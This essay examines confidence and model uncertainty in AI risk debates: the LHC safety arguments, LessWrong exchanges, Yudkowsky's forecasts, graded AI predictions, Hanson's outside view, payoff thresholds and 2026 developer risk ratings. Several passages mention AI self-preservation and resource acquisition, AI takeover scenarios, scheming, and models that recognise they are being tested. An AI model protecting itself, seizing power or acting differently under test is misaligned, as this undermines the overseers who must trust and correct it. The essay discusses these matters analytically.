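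### The collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the debate over whether the LHC might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a small black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that physicists had published no odds for such a disaster. However, at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

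People could ignore a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ if that figure were right, but the chance that the calculation is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how safe people should feel. The paper cites a remark by the physicist Lisa Randall, made about something else, that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the assumptions behind it are much more uncertain.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt. Physicists had more than one argument that the LHC was safe. They expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost immediately. In case it didn't, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued in 2008 that cosmic rays would already have produced such black holes, and that if these were dangerous, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

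Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the flaws are independent, and a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if both arguments fail. The overall risk is one in a billion. That is very reassuring, though it is still 10³¹ times as high as Mangano's limit. (The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without destroying anything, but this doesn't show which figure was better, because both predicted it.)

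Physicists had well-tested theories and a long natural experiment with cosmic rays, while Loosemore had only an untested design. A fairly generous reader might put the chance that his argument is sound at 90%, and the chance of a violent outcome if it is unsound at 10%. The risk is then at least 1%, however small the probability calculated from his constraints.

### A million equally confident statements

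In his 2008 essay *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky proposed another way to check extreme confidence. A person who is 99.99% sure of something should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and get about one wrong. At 99.9999%, the person should be able to make a million statements with about one error. Making that many at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take almost six years, and the person would probably make more than one mistake just from tiredness.

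Ord and colleagues make a similar point about arguments. They write that among a billion arguments that all look watertight, a reader would probably find many with hidden flaws.

An obvious objection is that extreme confidence is sometimes legitimate and doesn't take unusual intelligence. Suppose a lottery has sold a million tickets and will have one winner. Someone who says of each ticket that it won't win will make a million statements, each with 99.9999% confidence, and be wrong exactly once.

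Lottery claims also hold up under model uncertainty. Even if there is a 1% chance that the draw is rigged, any particular ticket still has a one-in-a-million chance of winning for a person who has no idea which ticket the cheats would favor. That person has no reason to think any ticket is likelier to win than the others, whether or not the draw is honest. Loosemore's claim is different because, if his argument fails, violence is no longer one of a million similar outcomes.

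Another LessWrong commenter suggested a thought experiment about how small one in a billion is. A machine prints a 1 every time if a certain religion is true, and a 0 or a 1 with equal probability if it is false. Someone who initially gave the religion a one-in-a-billion chance should still think it about as likely to be false as true after 30 ones in a row, since the chance of that happening if the religion were false is about one in a billion. The commenter implied that most people would be convinced much sooner, and that they must therefore have started with a higher probability than they thought.

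A second commenter changed the example so that somebody picks at random from a trillion variants of the religion, at most one of which is true. Even after 30 ones in a row, it is about a thousand times as likely that the run happened by chance as that the person picked the true variant. Both commenters can be right, because a tiny probability makes sense for a hypothesis that someone chose blindly from a huge set of rivals, but needs much more support if there was some reason to single that hypothesis out.

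This also limits how much people have to worry about unlikely disasters. If a predicted catastrophe is large enough, even a tiny probability of it might seem to justify almost any precaution, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this problem isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of many of the claims, but doubters can still ask where the numbers came from.

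### One chance in a billion

The most detailed argument about a tiny probability began in 2010, when multifoliaterose, a LessWrong member whose field was pure mathematics, criticized Yudkowsky for having too high an opinion of his own importance. He then told Yudkowsky that he gave a probability of less than 10⁻⁹ to Yudkowsky's "succeeding in playing a critical role on the Friendly AI project". Another member found it ironic that he had immediately followed a complaint about overconfidence with such an overconfident estimate.

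Yudkowsky wrote that he wished the laws of argument allowed him to declare that his critic, multifoliaterose, had blown himself up. He also asked what multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't.

The proposition was not very clear. One commenter pointed out that on one reading its probability was already 1, because Yudkowsky was SIAI's main researcher. Multifoliaterose seems to have meant a critical role in a project that succeeds. The commenter suggested splitting the probability of that into three parts: the chance that anyone ever creates a Friendly AI, the chance that SIAI contributes if someone does, and the chance that Yudkowsky contributes if SIAI does. The commenter asked which of these was most responsible for the estimate of one in a billion.

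Multifoliaterose gave two main reasons. The first was that people outside academia rarely make major discoveries now. He could name only two people without doctorates in mathematics or a related field who had produced memorable mathematics in the last 70 years or so. The second was his strong impression that computer scientists thought AGI was far out of reach. He compared SIAI to an institute founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whose members would have had very little chance of playing a decisive part in the proof.

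Those are good reasons to think Yudkowsky would probably fail. The Fermat comparison even has a plausible mechanism, because mathematicians needed ideas that nobody in the 1800s had. But none of this justifies putting his chance of success as low as one in a billion. Others disputed the first reason, pointing out that Yudkowsky was an amateur only in that he lacked a doctorate. He worked on the subject full-time, and people without doctorates had done a great deal in software.

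Another commenter tried to calculate a lower limit for the probability. They gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving in the not-too-distant future but accepted 1% for the sake of argument. They then assumed that there would be ten critical roles, and that everyone who might plausibly work on Friendly AI was equally likely to fill one. For the probability to be as low as one in a billion, there would have to be 100 million such people, all about as well qualified as Yudkowsky. The commenter counted only 3.3 million people in all computer and mathematical occupations, and guessed that one in a hundred of them had even heard of Friendly AI. In a separate comment, the same person or another participant estimated that fewer than a thousand people had publicly declared an intention to build a Friendly AI.

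| Number of equally likely candidates | Chance for each, with ten roles and a 1% chance that they ever exist |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in a billion |
| 3.3 million | 1 in 33 million |
| 33,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Multifoliaterose made some fair objections. The calculation assumed that a Friendly AI would come before an unfriendly one, and it left out differences in ability between researchers. He thought productivity in pure mathematics varied by many orders of magnitude, and he doubted that SIAI's researchers were near the top. He also expected many more people to enter the field if a breakthrough brought AGI within reach. All these points lower the estimate, but they would have to lower it by a factor of 100,000 to bring it from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a billion.

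A different commenter applied model uncertainty directly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one in a billion is the right figure and a 10% chance that 1 in 10,000 is. The overall probability is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 100,000. To defend his number, multifoliaterose needed to be almost certain that every model giving a much higher figure was wrong.

He might have defended it as a lottery claim, since few people ever play a critical role in anything so important. About 7 billion people were alive in 2010. If ten of them were certain to play critical roles, someone picked at random would have about a 1.4 in a billion chance of being one of them. His figure was therefore close to what he should have given a stranger, but Yudkowsky had spent years working on the problem, and almost nobody else had.

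Multifoliaterose did not accept the lower limit. He said that 10⁻⁹ still felt about right, and that intuition is often more reliable than breaking a probability into parts. He said he would raise the figure by several orders of magnitude, to perhaps one in a million, if Yudkowsky showed a strong ability to attract collaborators and work well with them, including elite academics in AI. In 2014 he added a note to one of his posts from that time, saying that its criticisms didn't apply to MIRI as it was in 2014, but he gave no new probability.

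### Easy calls

Pessimists have made very confident claims too. In a dialogue with Goertzel, Luke Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AGI will "almost certainly" pursue something other than human values, because those values are complex and fragile (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012). This mechanism gives his claim some support, but it shows only that there are many ways to get human values wrong, not how often competent people trying to get them right would fail.

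Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They distinguish between hard calls and easy calls. Nobody can predict how an ice cube's molecules will move after it falls into hot water, for example, but it is an easy call that the ice will melt. They believe people can likewise be confident that such a superintelligence would kill everyone without knowing how it would happen.

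Some predictions do work like this, but the ice cube comparison has to meet the same test as the third arm comparison. Ice melts in hot water because heat flows into it and because the molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways as water than as ice. The prediction about AI would be equally easy only if nearly all the minds that developers might produce were deadly and training could not reliably steer toward the exceptions. Critics of the counting argument about scheming dispute the second condition.

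Chess is another common example, since a beginner can be almost sure of losing to a strong program. The beginner loses because the program is much better at the game and selects moves that lead to its own win. This is a good argument that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but it assumes that there will be a conflict.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on a sudden leap in AI abilities. With gradual progress, developers might discover dangerous motives in systems too weak to kill everyone, and could learn from those systems. The outcome would then be harder to predict, because it would depend on what they revealed and how people responded.

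Model uncertainty affects pessimists and optimists equally. Suppose an optimist's argument implies a 0.01% chance of disaster and a pessimist's implies 99.99%. Each is 80% sure of their own argument, and each would give disaster a 50% chance if that argument were wrong. The optimist should then put the risk at about 10%, and the pessimist at about 90%. They still disagree a great deal, but each would need to be far more than 80% sure of their argument to justify the extreme figure.

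## Track records, stakes and the burden of proof

When people can't settle whether an argument is sound, they can still check how often the person making it has been right. Eliezer Yudkowsky's record is interesting because he has, at different times, been extremely confident that superintelligence would turn out well and that it would kill everyone.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had once thought the Singularity, the transformation he expected superintelligence to bring, was invulnerable. He accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity first, but thought that if humanity survived, the Singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even after he began to take Friendly AI into account, he didn't really believe he could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen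 but doesn't wear a seat belt.

In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He said he changed his mind because he understood optimization better, not because of an experiment. He had previously built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, including reasons to tolerate the risk of a fundamental mistake. He also blamed the culture of the field, in which researchers immediately lose status if they admit they aren't ready to write code.

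Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that he should have told himself, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." People can follow this rule without believing that disaster is likely. He later went well beyond it by predicting extinction.

A reader called Cormac asked Yudkowsky how much these failures had affected his confidence in his current thinking. It was a good question, because the essay's lesson applies to pessimism too. If careful arguments once persuaded him that a fatal plan was wise, they could also lead him to mistake a survivable plan for a fatal one. He could reply that he had avoided looking at the danger before 2002 and had studied it since. That is a reason to trust his later view more, but it doesn't justify near certainty.

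### Deferring to a pioneer

Ben Garfinkel examined the rest of the record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers would believe this because Yudkowsky had written it. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than one from any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

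Garfinkel's clearest examples were early predictions. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected people to misuse it with catastrophic results. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticized a 2008 scenario in which a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, write an AI that improves itself and soon takes over the world. When asked how big the jump might be, Yudkowsky said economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel pointed out that progress since then had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. He considered this example more disputable, since nobody has yet seen how the first AGI will arrive.

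Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked, which makes them hard to interpret. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 50 predictions with 90% confidence will get about five wrong, and a critic who lists only those five can make the forecaster look unreliable. Wrong predictions made with near certainty are more revealing. A calibrated forecaster who gives each of 50 independent predictions 99.9% has only about a 5% chance of getting even one wrong. But Yudkowsky called his nanotechnology date a guess and gave a 15-year range with his date for AI.

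In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about deference. He still thought Yudkowsky's track record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. When someone compared the nanotechnology forecast to a dumb high school essay, Garfinkel replied that very few young people start an organization because of such an essay.

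Garfinkel's main critic argued that people who open up a new subject have to make big claims and will get some of them wrong, so their track records will be mixed, while many people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deferring to him was mostly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker doesn't necessarily have reliable probability estimates, and that people now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

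Garfinkel is right about Yudkowsky's probabilities. Only a record of calibration would be a reason to adopt them, though Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments. His failed dates are weak evidence about whether an AGI would be friendly, because they were predictions of when it would arrive. His most relevant mistake on that question was believing that the Singularity was invulnerable, which was too optimistic.

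### Grading famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, assessed a wider range of forecasters. They sorted predictions into timelines, scenarios (if one thing happens, another will follow), plans, and general claims about the problems or behavior of AI. "If Goertzel finishes Novamente, we all die" would be a scenario. They then asked whether each prediction rested on a causal model, a trend projected forward without a known cause, the record of similar cases, a philosophical argument, or expert or non-expert judgement.

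Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive had a poor track record. In a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 gave dates for human-level AI. With dates after 2100 excluded, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. One reason for the poor record is that forecasters lack quick feedback, which also makes probabilities about AGI hard to calibrate.

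The paper also examines five famous predictions in detail.

| Prediction | Main support | Verdict of Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference: ten people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in a summer | Expert judgement and success with earlier problems | Very plausible at the time, and very wrong |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965: AI would run into serious obstacles | A pattern of early success followed by disappointment, and philosophy | Right about many obstacles, wrong that computers might be near their limit |
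| John Searle, 1980: a program can't truly understand | A thought experiment | No limit on what AI can do, but good criticism of the AI of the time |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999: what the world would be like in 2009 | Trends in computing and his own judgement | 42% of assessments found the statements true or weakly true |
| Steve Omohundro, 2008: AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources | Philosophical and mathematical argument | Shows that they could, not that they very likely would |

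The Dartmouth organizers included some of the best-qualified people in the world, and their proposal was careful and detailed. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI who compared the field to alchemy. Anyone choosing between them by credentials would have chosen wrongly.

Armstrong and colleagues preferred explicit models to expert judgement, partly because other people can check a model's assumptions. They also cited research from other fields in which experts often did better at designing a simple formula than at making predictions themselves. Kurzweil was their best example. Nine volunteers checked his book's statements about 2009 and found a respectable share of them true, but reviews he had commissioned rated 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 as correct. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential progress in computing deserved more trust than his judgement.

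Kurzweil's predictions depended on both explicit models and expert intuition, so they don't allow a clean comparison of the two. Explicit models can also be bad, but readers can see what a written chain of premises leaves out, which they can't do with an expert's intuition.

The paper's verdict on Omohundro also applies to the dispute over Friendly AI. The researchers found solid support for the claim that an AGI could behave dangerously unless programmed exceptionally well, but said the claim that it probably would needs extra assumptions. Humans, for instance, are intelligent, yet many don't seek power or try to improve themselves. The researchers gave the stronger claim some credit because critics kept proposing easy solutions that turned out to have flaws. That is a good reason to distrust the next easy solution, but it doesn't show that no difficult solution exists.

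### The outside view and its cases

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. Robin Hanson relied on it in his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson compared AI to the rare events that had sharply increased growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The economic part of this series came from his own paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which described two million years of world production as a combination of hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than 100 times as fast as the one before.

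From this record Hanson expected another jump, probably within a century, after which the economy might double in a week to a month. His outside view therefore led him to expect rapid change, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

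Hanson's favorite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to gaining dominant power. Hanson asked why a small team with a self-improving AI should do so much better.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison was flabbergasting. In *The Weak Inside View*, he agreed that the record of similar cases is the best guide to ordinary projects, where people are too optimistic and run into troubles they didn't foresee. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand every part. For something really new, he thought people could neither rely on similar cases nor calculate the outcome. They should examine the causes at work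 and draw only loose conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. For example, Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times faster replaced them, he expected progress to speed up, but he wouldn't say by how much.

One reader objected that chip designers already needed more help from computers with each generation just to maintain the same pace. Another complained that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't give a date he didn't know. His caution about dates is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with near certainty about extinction unless the evidence for extinction is as one-sided as he thinks the evidence for faster progress is.

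The two men also argued about what makes cases similar. Yudkowsky asked why farming belonged in the same category as a self-improving AI. Hanson replied that similarity depends on the purpose. A hammer's weight matters to someone packing a toolbox, for example, but someone hanging it on a wall as art cares about its texture and color. He took his categories from economists, who had used them for decades. Even so, the number of cases was unclear. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson wrote that the next singularity would be at least the third "and perhaps the fifth, depending on how you count".

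With so few cases, the choice of category has a large effect. A simple formula called the rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

(times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a jump in growth lets one small group take over. If farming and industry are the only past cases, neither led to a takeover, and the formula gives 25%. Yudkowsky regarded the origins of life and of human intelligence as takeovers. Including them makes two takeovers in four cases and raises the estimate to 50%.

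Neither figure is anywhere near Hanson's 1%, so he must have relied on more than a count. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, and he took this as a good sign for the future. This causal argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether AI developers can keep their discoveries to themselves, which the historical record alone can't settle.

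### The confidence that the stakes require

Even a well-supported probability doesn't tell people whether to build an AGI, because that also depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that success gains G, failure loses L, and not building changes nothing. If p is the probability of failure, building pays on average only if

(1 − p)G − pL > 0

which is the same as

p < G/(G + L)

| Loss from failure compared with gain from success | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
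|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times as large | about 0.1% |
| 1 million times as large | about 1 in 1 million |

A person who is 90% sure of a design may be justified in building it if the possible loss is small, but not if the loss is 1,000 times the gain. The stakes don't affect how sure the person ought to be, though. If building requires 99.9% confidence and the evidence supports only 90%, the evidence isn't good enough to justify building.

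In his 2010 essay on the Scary Idea, Goertzel complained that pointing out that a disaster is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. A LessWrong reader answered that a 1% chance would be enough reason to stop. The reader gave successful AI development a value of 1, the end of humanity a value of −1,000,000, and stopping to work on Friendliness a value of 0. The average result of continuing is then

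0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999

The reader then supposed that the Scary Idea had only a 1% chance of being correct. This lowers the overall chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000, but the average result is still about −99.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed payoffs. With these payoffs, nobody should continue unless the risk is below about one in a million. They also treat extinction as a million times as bad as success is good, although many people in this debate hoped that a friendly AGI would end disease and poverty. If success is as good as extinction is bad, the limit rises to 50%, far above a 1% risk.

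Even then, a 1% risk might justify a delay. If waiting lowers the chance of failure from p to r and costs D, it is worthwhile when

(p − r)(G + L) > D

If G and L are equal, a delay that reduces the risk from 1% to 0.5% is worth up to 1% of the value of success. If L is 1,000 times G, the same reduction is worth about five times the value of success. So the reader's conclusion can hold under more generous assumptions about the payoffs, as long as the delay makes the AI safer.

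Waiting might not be safer if somebody less careful builds an AGI in the meantime. Suppose another team is certain to go ahead if the first one waits, and its chance of failure is q. If the gain from success and the loss from failure, L, are the same for both teams, the first team should build whenever its own chance of failure, p, is less than q, however large L is. This argument for racing is powerful but frightening, because a team with a 50% chance of failure would be right to go ahead of one with a 60% chance, and everyone would still face even odds of disaster.

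Yudkowsky rejected this way of thinking in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve", and that even the best available project could kill everyone. Shane Legg objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Someone replied that there is no point in building AGI faster without knowing that the plan leads to a good outcome. The reply is right if waiting is an option. If it isn't, going first may reduce the danger, but the winner has no more reason to expect success.

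### Who has to prove what

People who can't agree on a prediction often argue about who has the burden of proof instead. Hanson wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why AI would suddenly take over. Goertzel wanted an argument that disaster was likely, while Yudkowsky wanted positive knowledge that it was safe to proceed.

A demand for proof determines what people will do if nobody meets it. Developers may build AGI in the meantime if the demand is for proof that it is dangerous, but not if the demand is for proof that it is safe. In 2010 nobody could prove either, so choosing which proof to demand amounted to choosing whether development could go ahead.

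Societies use both defaults. A criminal court acquits a defendant if the prosecution can't prove guilt, because most people think punishing the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. But drug regulators generally keep a new medicine off the market until its maker provides evidence that it is safe, and the maker is the one who can run the trials. By the same reasoning, if a mistake would be irreversible and little would be lost by waiting, the developers of an AGI should have to show that it is safe. The case for this default is weaker if waiting would only let someone more reckless make the decision.

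A burden of proof governs what people should do, and failing to meet it isn't evidence for the other side. Yudkowsky complained about researchers who responded to his warnings by asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He was right that their ignorance gave them no reason to expect success, but it didn't show that they would fail either. Their chances depended on how rare friendly designs are, which was disputed.

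### "Very low" risk in 2026

AI developers now publish judgements about whether their models are safe enough to release. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered the risk that the model's own actions, leaving aside deliberate misuse by people, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It called this risk "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic gave its later models similar ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model and its pre-release tests, says the model poses very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.8 very low, but higher than for the models that came before Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable system. A rating of "very low" can stay the same while the risk grows. Most people would probably call both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200 very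 low, but if failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as success would do good, only the smaller risk is acceptable.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) argues mainly by comparison. Anthropic had already assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties, so Anthropic saw no reason to be more worried about it. This is an outside view based on one similar model. It sensibly avoids repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

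An outside critic raised a similar problem about an earlier model in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*. Because Opus 4.8 didn't advance beyond Mythos Preview, Anthropic had applied the earlier findings to it instead of writing a new risk report. The critic argued that the card's reassurance "outruns the evidence" in places, since the tests might not measure what they were supposed to and the model might recognize them as tests. The critic didn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

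The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), disagreed that the model's failures in some research experiments were reassuring. In one 24-hour study that cost $10,000, the model did nothing for eight hours. He argued that a smart user would have stepped in, and that people should judge the model by what such a user could get out of it.

In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), his review of the earlier card, Mowshowitz warned that the lack of a big disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. He is right, for the same reason that a forecaster's clean record on very rare events proves little. Even if every release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a 90% chance that ten releases in a row caused none.
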